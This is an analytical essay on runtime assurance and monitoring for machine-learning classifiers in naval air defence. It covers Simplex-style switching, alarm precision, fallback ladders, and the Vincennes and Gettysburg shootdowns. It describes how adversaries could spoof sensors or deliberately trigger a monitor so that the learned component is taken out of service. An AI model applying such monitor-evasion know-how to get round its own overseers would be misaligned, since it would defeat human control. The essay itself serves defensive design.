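Some useful cross-checks need no extra software. Hershey and colleagues recommend that crews routinely compare digital readings with others that reach them by a different path, much as a pilot flying in cloud scans several instruments. At least one of these readings should preferably come from an instrument that does not depend on a computer, such as an analogue depth gauge on a submarine.

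A navigator can check the ship's digital heading against a magnetic compass, after correcting the compass reading for variation, the angle between magnetic and true north, and for deviation, the effect of the ship's metal. If the compass reads 095°, with 4° of westerly variation and 1° of westerly deviation, the true heading is 090°. If the digital display shows 110°, either the display or the compass is wrong. The compass is too coarse to expose a heading error of half a degree, but it can reveal a large one, which a comparison of radar with camera would miss.

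Turning the ship provides another test. If it turns 30° to starboard, the bearings of distant sonar contacts, measured from the bow, should all move 30° to port. A contact whose bearing doesn't change may be noise from the ship itself or false data in the display. Hershey and colleagues suggest watching for this during course changes. The check is particularly useful because the crew chooses when to turn, and anyone falsifying the display would have to move the false contacts to match.

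Looking outside is still useful for a similar reason. Wright describes experiments on a research vessel in which splashing water made a weather sensor report maximum wind speed on a calm day, an error that anyone on deck could notice. In another test, electromagnetic interference with the heading sensor made the radar picture swing wildly on both analogue and digital sets from different manufacturers. Wright reports that the project detected such problems reliably but gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

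Comparing two screens on the bridge may be a poor substitute for looking outside. Longo, Russo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* that radar images and AIS messages on many civilian ships travel over one network, using protocols that do not verify the sender. In a simulation, they showed that malicious software on the network could change the radar picture and make other equipment show matching data, so an officer comparing the radar with the electronic chart would find no discrepancy. Human observation is also limited, since a lookout cannot see far in fog or judge the speed of a missile still below the horizon.

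### When no second sensor can help

A stealthy contact may be visible to only one sensor. Suppose a camera has a 60% chance of detecting a small drone, the radar has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. At least one will detect it 68% of the time, but both will only 12% of the time. Requiring confirmation before any alert would suppress more than four-fifths of the available warnings. The frigate's trust boundary therefore requires confirmation to dismiss a threat but not to alert the crew.

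A warship that switches off its radar to stay hidden loses its most useful independent check. It can still use cameras, listen for radio and radar signals, and receive AIS, but a camera or radio receiver generally gives a direction without a reliable distance. If a receiver measures the direction of a ship's radar with a typical error of one degree, an AIS position passes a check at the 99% level when its bearing is within about 2.6 degrees of the measurement. At a range of 20 km, this allows about 900 m on either side of the measured bearing, and the AIS position could also be many kilometres too near or too far along the same line.

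The frigate can estimate the distance by moving. If it travels 2 km across the line of sight, the bearing of a stationary ship 20 km away changes by 5.7 degrees, and the bearing of one 40 km away changes by 2.9 degrees. At 10 metres per second this takes more than three minutes, which may be acceptable for identifying a merchant ship but is far too slow for a missile. A second warship could measure the bearing from another position, although an enemy may detect the radio transmission that sends the result. The captain could also switch the radar on briefly, but must weigh the value of one good measurement against the risk of being found. Until the captain decides, the monitor should mark the contact as unconfirmed and show which sensors are off.

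A coordinated deception is harder still to detect, because the false evidence agrees. When Walter and colleagues tested a basic version of their system, they fooled it with well-placed AIS messages and a small real object, such as a buoy, that appeared on both radar and camera, so they added the size check. Each further check forces the deceiver to match another property. A decoy for a tanker would need to return a large enough echo, move realistically, produce the right radio emissions and look like a tanker on camera. Walter and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain little practical benefit from using an object as large as the ship it imitates. That may be true for someone trying to confuse a research vessel, but a navy might consider the expense worthwhile to draw missiles away from a valuable ship.

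An adversary may not need false data to deceive the system. A real fishing boat that carries concealed weapons, broadcasts its true position and moves like other fishing boats will pass all four kinds of check. The sensors can confirm that the boat is there and that it is a fishing boat, but not what its crew intends.

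## What the system does when the sources disagree

When a monitor finds that two sources disagree, the system still has to act, often before anyone knows which is wrong. The frigate's radar may show a contact at missile height while the classifier still reports an airliner. Engineers who build aircraft and robots face a similar problem when a capable but unproven controller issues a doubtful command. One established answer is the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance, which enforces safety while a system operates instead of relying only on proof beforehand.

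### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers have proved that it can keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine's state is within a known range. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the baseline controller if the command would take the machine out of that range.

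*Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. From a speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover stops within a distance of v²/(2a). Braking can prevent a collision only while this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Suppose the rover is moving at 4 metres per second, 5 m from a rock, and can brake or accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 4 m to stop. The neural controller commands full acceleration, and the decision module looks ahead one step of a tenth of a second. After that step the rover would be 4.59 m from the rock and need 4.41 m to stop, so the module allows the command. After a second step of full acceleration it would be 4.16 m away and need 4.84 m, so the module rejects the next command and brakes. The rover stops 18 cm short of the rock.

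The system has to switch before anything has visibly gone wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from the smaller set in which the machine can also avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

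F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor called three times for a recovery. At the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unproven controller here was the pilot, but the safety guarantee does not depend on what the main controller is. Engineers can therefore replace that controller without repeating the safety proof, which would suit a navy that often retrains its models.

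### Checking the backup plan at run time

Proving the baseline controller safe in advance is often the hardest part of Simplex. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with a check at every step:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller, which may itself be an unproven neural network, extends that command into a sequence ending in something the machine can do indefinitely, such as standing still.
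3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If it stays safe throughout, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. If the sequence fails, or the simulation takes too long, the module keeps the sequence it stored earlier.
5. The machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

The safety proof requires the machine to start with a stored sequence that is permanently safe. Each step either continues that sequence or replaces it with another that has passed the check, so the stored sequence remains safe after every step, whatever the two controllers produce.

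A module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe way out and the baseline controller and decision module identify one whenever it exists. In a simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

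### Run-time assurance in aviation and space

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) presents a NASA and Boeing design based on the 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, an aviation standard that defines an architecture for run-time assurance. The paper tests the monitoring on a simulated aircraft that a neural network guides along a runway using camera images. The monitor reads the network's output and can also use more trusted data, such as a redundant sensor. If it detects a violation, a switch replaces the network's output with a fallback's. The proposed fallbacks range from estimating position from speed and heading to stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

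The failure rate depended heavily on how far the aircraft was allowed to stray from the centre line. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, and about half failed with a limit of 40 feet. With a very loose limit, nearly all runs would pass, but the aircraft might leave the runway.

Grosvenor and colleagues observe that recent work in civil aviation, space and nuclear power is converging on the same pattern, in which a learned component operates behind an independent monitor and within hard limits, and a person can override it. Their sources include research papers, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, so they indicate a direction more than a settled requirement. In the group's own 2026 space-tracking test, a learned model combined with validated orbital physics scored best of five methods at judging collision risk in orbit. This suggests that external checks need not reduce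 accuracy, though the researchers work for the company that built the system. Orbits are also easier to predict than an attacker's decisions because they follow well-known physics.

### Does the pattern transfer to a command system?

Simplex can protect a machine only if the machine can reach a safe state. The rover can brake, a drone can land, and a group of aircraft can circle until a person intervenes. A frigate may be hit if it withholds fire, and may kill friendly forces or airline passengers if it fires. Neither choice is always safe, so no baseline controller, however well designed, can offer the guarantee that Simplex gives a rover.

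Simplex also assumes that the decision module can determine the state of the machine. The rover can measure its speed and its distance from the rock. The frigate can measure how a contact moves, but the sources disagree about the contact's identity. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies and industry reports, notes that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Monitors therefore rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the input data. Such a change can show that current contacts differ from the training data, but not which labels are wrong.

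The decision module must predict what will happen next. Physical models can predict a missile's path well enough for a few seconds, but no comparable model exists for a pilot's intentions. An airliner and an attacking aircraft can fly the same course until shortly before an attack.

The trusted part must be ready when the system switches to it. The frigate partly meets this condition, because the software that ranks contacts by motion runs all the time and does not need the classifier. That software can take over the ranking, but it cannot identify contacts.

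The idea of a point of no return transfers best. Engineers can calculate the last moment at which a ship's order to fire can still stop an incoming missile.

Simplex suits other naval tasks better. A bridge officer who cannot tell whether a camera contact is real can usually slow down. Staff ashore whose planning tool contradicts the fuel records can often wait for someone to check. Both tasks have something close to a safe state, although slowing down could be dangerous in crowded waters or under attack.

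### A deadline and a default action

In combat, a decision deadline and a default action can take the place of the missing safe state. The deadline is the last moment at which the crew can still choose freely, and the default is what happens if the disagreement remains unresolved by then. If R is the range at detection, r the closest acceptable interception, v the missile's speed and t the time from the order to the interception, then

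time to decide = (R − r)/v − t

Suppose the frigate detects a missile at 30 km and must intercept it at least 5 km away, and that interception takes 13 seconds from the order. If the missile travels at 300 metres per second, the crew has about 70 seconds to decide, or 17 radar sweeps. At 1,000 metres per second, the crew has 12 seconds, or three sweeps. Reserving another 13 seconds for a second shot would leave no time to decide in the faster case.

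The default depends on how likely the threat is and how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the contact is a threat, H the harm if it hits the ship and K the harm if the ship shoots down a harmless aircraft. If the ship's missile always works, firing causes less expected harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × K, which means

p > K/(K + H)

If shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as failing to stop a real threat, firing is justified when the probability that the aircraft is a threat exceeds 50%. If commanders consider shooting down a harmless aircraft four times as bad, this threshold is 80%. If the ship's missile also stops only 70% of real threats, firing achieves less and the threshold rises to about 85%.

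The formula cannot determine how to weigh a ship's crew against an airliner's passengers, but every default implies a weighting, even if nobody has written it down. Commanders and governments should therefore choose that weighting in advance, through the rules that govern when a ship may fire, rather than leave it to a programmer choosing a threshold. In the invented defaults below, an officer still has to approve any shot.

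| Disagreement | Action before the deadline | Default at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "airliner", but low and fast like a missile | Keep it at the top of the list; prepare weapons and decoys | Recommend firing |
| Labelled "missile", but at an airliner's height with a civil transponder reply | Hail it; ask another ship for a measurement | Hold fire; prepare decoys |
| Labelled "threat" from one sensor, when the others could not have detected it | Point other sensors at it | Hold fire; turn the ship and use decoys |
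| Labelled "harmless", but the checking sensor is broken | Treat the contact as unlabelled | Rank it by motion and alert the officer |

Using decoys and jammers is the closest option to a safe state, because using them by mistake rarely kills anyone. However, a ship carries few decoys, and jamming can reveal the ship's position. The system should have its default response ready before it begins a check, as Black-Box Simplex does with its stored sequence, because the check may not finish in time.

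### How often an alarm is right

The frigate's classifier makes 10 wrong labels and 990 correct ones a day. If the monitor catches 90% of the wrong labels and also flags 2% of the correct ones, it misses one wrong label a day and raises 9 true alarms and about 20 false ones. Fewer than a third of its alarms are then right.

If e is the share of labels that are wrong, c the share of wrong labels the monitor catches and f the share of correct labels it flags, then

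share of alarms that are right = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

Improving the classifier lowers the share of alarms that are right. With only one wrong label a day, the same monitor would still raise 20 false alarms but only about 0.9 true ones, so only 4% would be right. The ship would be safer, but the crew would have even less reason to take an alarm seriously. To make half the alarms right at the original error rate, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.9%.

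The classifier's most dangerous error, labelling a real threat "harmless", is rarer still and happens about once in 50 days. In that time the monitor raises about 1,440 alarms and catches 0.9 of these errors on average, so only one alarm in 1,600 concerns a real threat labelled as harmless.

If the monitor sounds an alarm only for disagreements about the 60 tracks a day that the conventional rules put on the operators' list, and logs the rest, the crew hears fewer than two alarms a day instead of 29. About one alarm in 96 then concerns a threat labelled as harmless. These figures hold only if the error rates are the same for close and distant tracks, which a navy would need to check against its logs.

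### Waiting before the switch and before the return

Under a persistence rule, the system ignores a disagreement unless it lasts for a set time. The runway monitor from He and colleagues raises an alarm if the aircraft's heading error exceeds 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. The two limits stop the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the error hovers around 10 degrees.

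Suppose the frigate's monitor requires a disagreement on two successive radar sweeps before raising an alarm. If the checks on each sweep are independent, it catches 81% of wrong labels instead of 90%, while the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.04%. It then raises about eight true alarms and fewer than one false alarm a day, so about 95% of its alarms are correct.

But many false flags will last longer than one sweep. If a merchant crew has entered the wrong length for its ship, for example, the sources will disagree on every sweep. If half of the 20 false flags have lasting causes, about ten false alarms a day will remain alongside the eight true ones. Waiting also uses a third of the 12 seconds available for the fastest missile, so the persistence rule should depend on the deadline. The system can wait several sweeps before raising an alarm about a slow contact, but it should raise one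 at once for a fast contact.

Returning to the learned component needs a stricter test than leaving it, or the system may keep switching back and forth. Phan and colleagues note that in traditional Simplex, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. Their neural version returns control to the neural controller after a simulation shows that no new switch will be needed for a set time, or once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. While the baseline controller has control, the neural controller still produces commands, which the machine does not carry out, and the system retrains it on its mistakes.

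The frigate can use the rover's trial period but not its retraining, because the crew may not know what a contact really was, whereas a simulation can show that the rover would have hit the rock. The classifier can instead send its labels only to the log until the monitor has accepted 30 in a row, which takes about 43 minutes at 1,000 labels a day. If heavy rain made the classifier wrong 20% of the time, it would pass this test about once in 700 attempts, assuming independent errors. A classifier working at its normal 1% error rate would pass 42% of the time, because false flags would often restart the count. Thirty easy contacts in clear weather would also be weak evidence that the classifier had become reliable in rain.

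### Provoking the switch on purpose

An opponent who knows these rules can add to the crew's work without fooling the classifier, by deliberately creating disagreements. The opponent might send false AIS messages that conflict with the frigate's radar until the monitor takes the classifier out of service. The crew would then have only the simpler mode, which leaves 60 tracks a day on the operators' list, compared with ten when the classifier and the endorsing check are in use.

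The delay before the classifier returns to service makes this attack easier. If each provocation disables the classifier for 43 minutes, about 33 a day would keep it off permanently. A longer delay would prevent more accidental switching, but each provocation would also disable the classifier for longer.

The Black-Box safety theorem holds for any disturbance within the limits of its model, even one that an opponent chooses. But the opponent may still make the machine reject useful commands, for example to keep an aircraft circling. Circling is safe for the aircraft, but a warship stuck in a less capable mode is easier to attack.

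Designers can limit what an attacker gains by causing a disagreement if they disable the classifier one track at a time. With 1,000 contacts, a disagreement about one removes only that contact's label, and the classifier continues to work on the other 999. Designers can also require evidence from the ship's own radar before disabling the whole classifier, because false AIS messages are easier to send than false radar echoes.

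The system should respond to a burst of disagreements even if it looks deliberate, because a real failure in bad weather could also produce one. It is safer to switch to the simpler mode and let the officer shorten the delay before switching back after finding the cause. The most useful protection is a simpler mode good enough that an opponent gains little by forcing the ship into it.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

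People will have to settle some disagreements that the rules do not resolve. Two US Navy inquiries show how this can fail, although neither case involved a machine-learning component.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civil traffic. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat.

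A watchstander who interrogated the aircraft's transponder saw a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The aircraft was an airliner and was not sending that code. The watchstander had set the equipment to accept replies from the area of the airfield, and the setting did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from another aircraft.

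When the airliner was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, another watchstander reported that it was descending, although it was actually climbing. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report, Rogers decided to fire. Three others supported the report, but the investigation could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. The Aegis system had collected accurate data, so the ship already had evidence that contradicted the spoken reports.

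Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in an endorsement of the report that neither mistake was critical. Without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label mattered more than the misidentification. The contact was approaching and had not answered radio warnings, as an attacker might, but so might an airliner whose crew was not listening on those frequencies.

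Crowe's judgement deserves some caution because he was at the top of the chain of command. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

The endorsement recommended that a senior watchstander confirm reports that change the tactical picture just before firing. It also suggested examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. The officers could then have compared the spoken report with the radar measurement without searching another screen.

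### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed close behind the second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not step in firmly enough to prevent a mistake.

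Excerpts from the partly redacted investigation show that several cross-checks had failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group. The IFF equipment, which identifies friendly aircraft by their coded replies, had failed repeatedly. Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was also unreliable. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An early-warning aircraft had radar trouble.

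The watchstanders did not know that IFF was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly".

A system that wrongly assumes a sensor is working can mistake a missing reply for evidence that a friendly contact is hostile. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a contact is friendly, and that working IFF equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and none from missiles. If the equipment works and there is no reply, the chance that the contact is friendly falls to about 15%. If the equipment is broken, the chance remains 90%. A monitor must therefore check whether each sensor is working and mark any comparison that depends on a broken one as unavailable.

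Asking another ship might not have solved the problem. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF interoperability fault affected ships across the fleet, so a second ship could have had the same fault. Another officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system. Ranking by motion might not have helped either, because a jet returning to a carrier flies towards the ships it is protecting, as an attacking missile would.

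The investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The cruiser had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, as TWZ notes, so the crews had little practice resolving conflicts between sources together.

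Air Force Times reports that a call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit. The strike group's battle watch captain ordered a halt almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late. A standing rule could require the ship to stop firing at similar contacts after a credible friendly-fire report, until an officer has checked them. The rule would need a way to authenticate such reports, because an opponent could fake one to stop the ship from defending itself.

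Mistakes like *Gettysburg*'s also happen between aircraft. US Central Command attributed the loss of a US F-16 on 4 December 2026 to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Experiments in simulated cockpits since the 1990s have found that people using a usually reliable aid miss events it does not report, and sometimes follow its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradict it. The participants were students and pilots, so these experiments do not establish how strong the effect would be among the frigate's crew in combat.

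Frequent false alarms can add to the problem. An operator who has seen that 99 in every 100 of the classifier's labels are correct, and that two in every three of the monitor's alarms are false, will tend to trust the classifier over the monitor. This is reasonable on average but wrong in the cases the monitor exists to catch. The display should therefore give the reason for an alarm, such as "Airliner label conflicts with height of 5 metres", so that the operator can judge the evidence instead of having to trust a general warning light.

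Designers can also make the operator's judgement more independent by showing the measurements and asking for an identification before revealing the classifier's label. If this takes ten seconds, it is practical with a 70-second deadline, but a 12-second deadline leaves only two seconds to resolve any disagreement. The crew would then depend largely on the default the commander had chosen.

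## Fallback modes: what must still work without the learned component

If the monitor takes the frigate's classifier out of service, the crew must still be able to tell airliners from missiles. A fallback mode lets them do this. Its definition should state which people and equipment it needs, how many contacts it can handle and how fast, and what it cannot do.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, expresses the idea as a formula. For an input i, let o be the AI's output and F(i) the result of the fallback. Then

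released output = o if a check admits it, and F(i) if not

The framework allows F(i) to be empty, because rejecting a bad answer does not produce a good one. Engineers need separate evidence that the fallback is available and that its results are good enough.

If F(i) is empty, the crew can switch the component off but has no fallback to replace it. The display then shows "not classified", which is acceptable for a distant aircraft flying away but not for a possible missile.

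A spare copy is not a fallback mode either. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, an article by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, uses "failover" for repeating an action on another copy and "fallback" for reaching the same result by a different mechanism. A second processor running the frigate's classifier is failover, so it will give the same wrong label as the first.

Gradual loss of performance differs from both because nobody chooses it. In heavy rain the classifier may become less accurate while the crew carries on as before. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, requires a degraded mode to have an explicit limit on what it can do, so that nobody treats it as normal operation with somewhat worse results.

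The International Maritime Organization makes a similar distinction in a code for autonomous cargo ships, annexed to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A ship is in a "degraded state" when something deviates from normal and could lead to a fallback. It enters a predefined "fallback state" when it can no longer stay within its operating limits. The steps for entering and leaving that state must also be predefined and testable, and a risk assessment may call for more than one independent fallback state at any time. The code is voluntary and excludes warships, but a navy could adopt the definitions unchanged.

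### What the ship must still be able to do

A ship does not need a fallback for every function. Hershey and colleagues say designers should protect a ship's functions in this order: ship safety, self-protection, mission-specific functions, then convenience. The table applies this order to the frigate.

| Function | Example | Minimum without learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Ship safety | Avoiding collision and grounding | Full function, by hand if necessary |
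| Self-protection | Defence against missiles | Find and rank the most urgent contacts in time to act |
| Mission | Identifying every aircraft near a convoy | Identify fewer aircraft or cover a smaller area |
| Convenience | Summaries of routine messages | None |

For ship safety and self-protection, Hershey and colleagues want redundant equipment that has no single point of failure, works in isolation from the tactical network and depends on computers as little as possible. They acknowledge that there is little agreement on which functions are critical or how much to spend on protecting them. They suggest a standard under which the ship keeps enough sensors, instruments and control to manoeuvre without increasing its exposure to enemy fire. A ship that met only this standard could withdraw from a fight but might not be able to win it.

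Their plan for existing ships would first add manual backups for manoeuvring, navigation, electrical power, cooling and fresh water, so that the ship could return to port, and then for damage control and force protection. Air and missile defence is among the more complex systems, and changes to these would have to compete with other upgrades. The hardest part of self-protection may therefore come late, even though self-protection ranks second. Sailors cannot plot and engage a fast missile by hand in a minute, so the frigate's fallback for that task must be automatic but not learned.

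### Three fallbacks for the frigate

The frigate can arrange its alternatives as a ladder, on which each step down gives up some performance and depends on less equipment:

- **An earlier frozen model.** The ship keeps the previous approved classifier, whose weights no longer change.
- **Rules and a conventional tracker.** Software with no trained parts follows each contact and classifies it by written rules.
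- **Manual plotting.** Operators mark contacts from the radar picture on a chart, work out course and speed, and report by voice.

| Failure | Earlier model | Rules and tracker | Manual plotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update to the classifier | Works | Works | Works |
| A weakness that all versions of the classifier share | Fails | Works | Works |
| Loss of the processors that run the learned models | Fails | Works if on separate processors | Works |
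| Broken transponder equipment | May mislabel contacts | Loses one kind of evidence | Loses one kind of evidence |
| Loss of the combat system's computers | Fails | Fails | Works if the radar display and voice circuits do |
| Loss of the radar | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Leaves only lookouts and other sensors |

The earlier model is also a learned component, so it is more a spare than a true fallback. It helps when the latest update introduced the fault, but successive versions usually share much of their training data and design. If neither version was trained on a new kind of drone, both may classify it as a bird. An input crafted to fool one version may also fool the other.

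The crew may not know whether the latest update caused a fault. If the update causes half of all failures, reverting to the earlier model fixes only that half. In the other cases, the crew keeps receiving wrong labels from a model it has just chosen to trust. The officer may have time to try the earlier model and compare the results if the contact is slow, but the system should switch directly to the rules for a fast one.

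### The conventional tracker

The usual non-learned tracker is a Kalman filter. It blends each prediction with the next measurement, as the frigate's tracker did for the approaching aircraft, and calculates the weight K from the expected errors:

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. If each has a typical error of 100 m, P and R are both 10,000 square metres and K is 0.5. Blending reduces the variance to (1 − K) × P, which is 5,000 square metres, or a typical error of 71 m. The filter then adds an allowance for any turn the aircraft might make before the next sweep. If engineers set this allowance too low, the filter may lose an aircraft that turns sharply, but if they set it too high, the track jumps about with every measurement error.

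A full filter estimates speed as well as position, and the speed estimate takes several sweeps to settle. With position errors of 100 m and a sweep every four seconds, a speed estimated from two sweeps has a typical error of 35 metres per second. Fitting a straight line through six sweeps reduces the error to 6 metres per second but takes 20 seconds. The rules should therefore not depend on small differences in speed when a contact first appears.

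### How the rules classify a contact

*Air Threat Assessment*, a 2002 paper by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises US Navy interviews and experiments on how officers who had served in air defence aboard Aegis ships judge aircraft. The officers drew on 18 kinds of evidence in all but typically used six to 13 for any one aircraft. The six most important were the aircraft's origin, its reply to the transponder challenge, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from a civil air route and its radar emissions.

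Officers first guessed the type of aircraft, which gave them a set of expected values and a starting threat rating. They then compared the evidence with these values and adjusted the rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots added 1.8. Liebhaber and Feher turned this procedure into a rule-based program that always checks the six main items and checks the others only if one of the six is unexpected.

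The program's ratings had a correlation of 0.708 with those of 17 experienced officers, so they accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings. This is encouraging for a fallback made of written rules, but the test didn't measure how often the program or the officers were right about real aircraft.

The frigate could use a simpler set of rules that scores each contact on speed, altitude, transponder reply, emissions and closest approach. In this invented example, a total score of 4 or more means "threat", −2 or less means "harmless", and anything in between means "unknown".

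| Evidence | Points | Missile | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Over 200 m/s: +2 | 270 m/s: +2 | 250 m/s: +2 |
| Altitude | Below 100 m: +3; above 6,000 m: −2 | 10 m: +3 | 10,000 m: −2 |
| Transponder | Coded friendly reply: −6; civil reply: −2; no reply to working equipment: +1 | No reply: +1 | Civil reply: −2 |
| Emissions | Missile's homing radar: +4; civil weather radar: −1 | None detected: 0 | Weather radar: −1 |
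| Closest approach | Within 2 km: +2 | 0 km: +2 | 15 km: 0 |
| Total | | 8: threat | −3: harmless |

Altitude and the transponder account for most of the difference between these two contacts' totals. Speed contributes nothing, because an airliner cruises almost as fast as many anti-ship missiles fly. If an attacker gave the missile a false civil transponder reply, its total would fall only to 5, and it would still be classed as a threat. If the frigate's transponder equipment failed, the airliner's total would rise to −1 and its label would change to "unknown", which is less useful but not yet dangerous.

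A friendly fighter is more vulnerable to that failure. Suppose one flies at 250 m/s and a height of 300 m towards a carrier beside the frigate. With its coded reply, it scores −2 and the rules label it harmless. Without the reply, it scores 4 if the software has registered that the equipment is broken and 5 if it has not, so the rules label it a threat either way. A similar failure contributed to USS *Gettysburg* shooting down the American jet. TWZ lists out-of-date information on the display among the cruiser's intermittent transponder faults. Air Force Times adds that the Link 16 data link was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., some two hours before the missiles were fired. Rules that rely on transponder replies need to check how old each reply is, and they should not label a contact a threat on speed and course alone when the equipment is down.

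Adding up points can also hide a decisive fact. Liebhaber and Feher found that officers did not simply add up the evidence, and that one conflicting item among the six could change their rating. But the officers tended to keep their first guess about the type of aircraft and interpret conflicting evidence to fit it, offering an explanation in about 36% of such cases. Software that copied this habit could keep a wrong first guess, so it is safer to test every contact against every type. It is also safer to treat physical impossibilities, such as an airliner flying at five metres, as separate rules that no total can outweigh.

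The rules are weakest where a learned classifier may be most useful. A small drone flying towards the ship at 50 m/s and a height of 150 m scores only 3, as does a light aircraft on the same path. Both remain "unknown" until someone looks at them.

### A ladder built for payment fraud

The most detailed published example of such a ladder comes from finance. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Trustly, which handles payments directly from customers' bank accounts. Before each payment goes through, a model uses data from the customer's bank to estimate the risk of fraud.

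If a bank's data feed fails, the fraud-detection system switches to a model trained without the missing data. If the main model is slow or unavailable, the system may call it again. If no model responds, a small model embedded in the main payment software takes over. On a measure of how well a model finds fraud without flagging honest payments, the largest gap between the main model and one trained without the missing data was about 9%. The gap for the small embedded model was about 58%, but fewer than one payment in ten million reached it.

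Training a model without the missing data would also suit the frigate. A classifier that expects a transponder reply may behave unpredictably when the equipment fails, whereas one trained without transponder data is unaffected, and engineers can measure its error rate in advance. Covering every possible loss would take 2^N − 2 models for N groups of data, because each model uses some of the groups but not all. Polleti and colleagues give the maximum as N!, which is right for their example of three groups but not in general. The frigate's five kinds of source would require 30 models, and the navy would probably keep only the few that cover the most likely losses.

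Their treatment of time also applies to the frigate. If the system must answer within 300 milliseconds and waits 100 for each attempt, one call and two retries leave no time for a fallback. Running the alternatives in parallel avoids the delay but takes more computing power, so Polleti and colleagues suggest doing so only for high-value payments. The frigate could likewise run every alternative for contacts that might reach it within two minutes, and only the rules for the rest.

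The architecture handles missing or corrupted data and slow or absent models, which the system can usually detect, but it does not protect against a confident wrong answer from a model that seems to be working normally. Every fallback, including the last, is also a statistical risk model, so a new type of fraud might get past all of them. A frigate may not survive one bad decision, as a payment company often can, so it needs a fallback that does not depend on a trained model.

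### Forty unlabelled tracks

Suppose 40 aircraft are in view when the classifier fails, and no rule-based classifier is running. Two operators must identify them by hand, at 30 seconds each:

40 × 30 seconds / 2 = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

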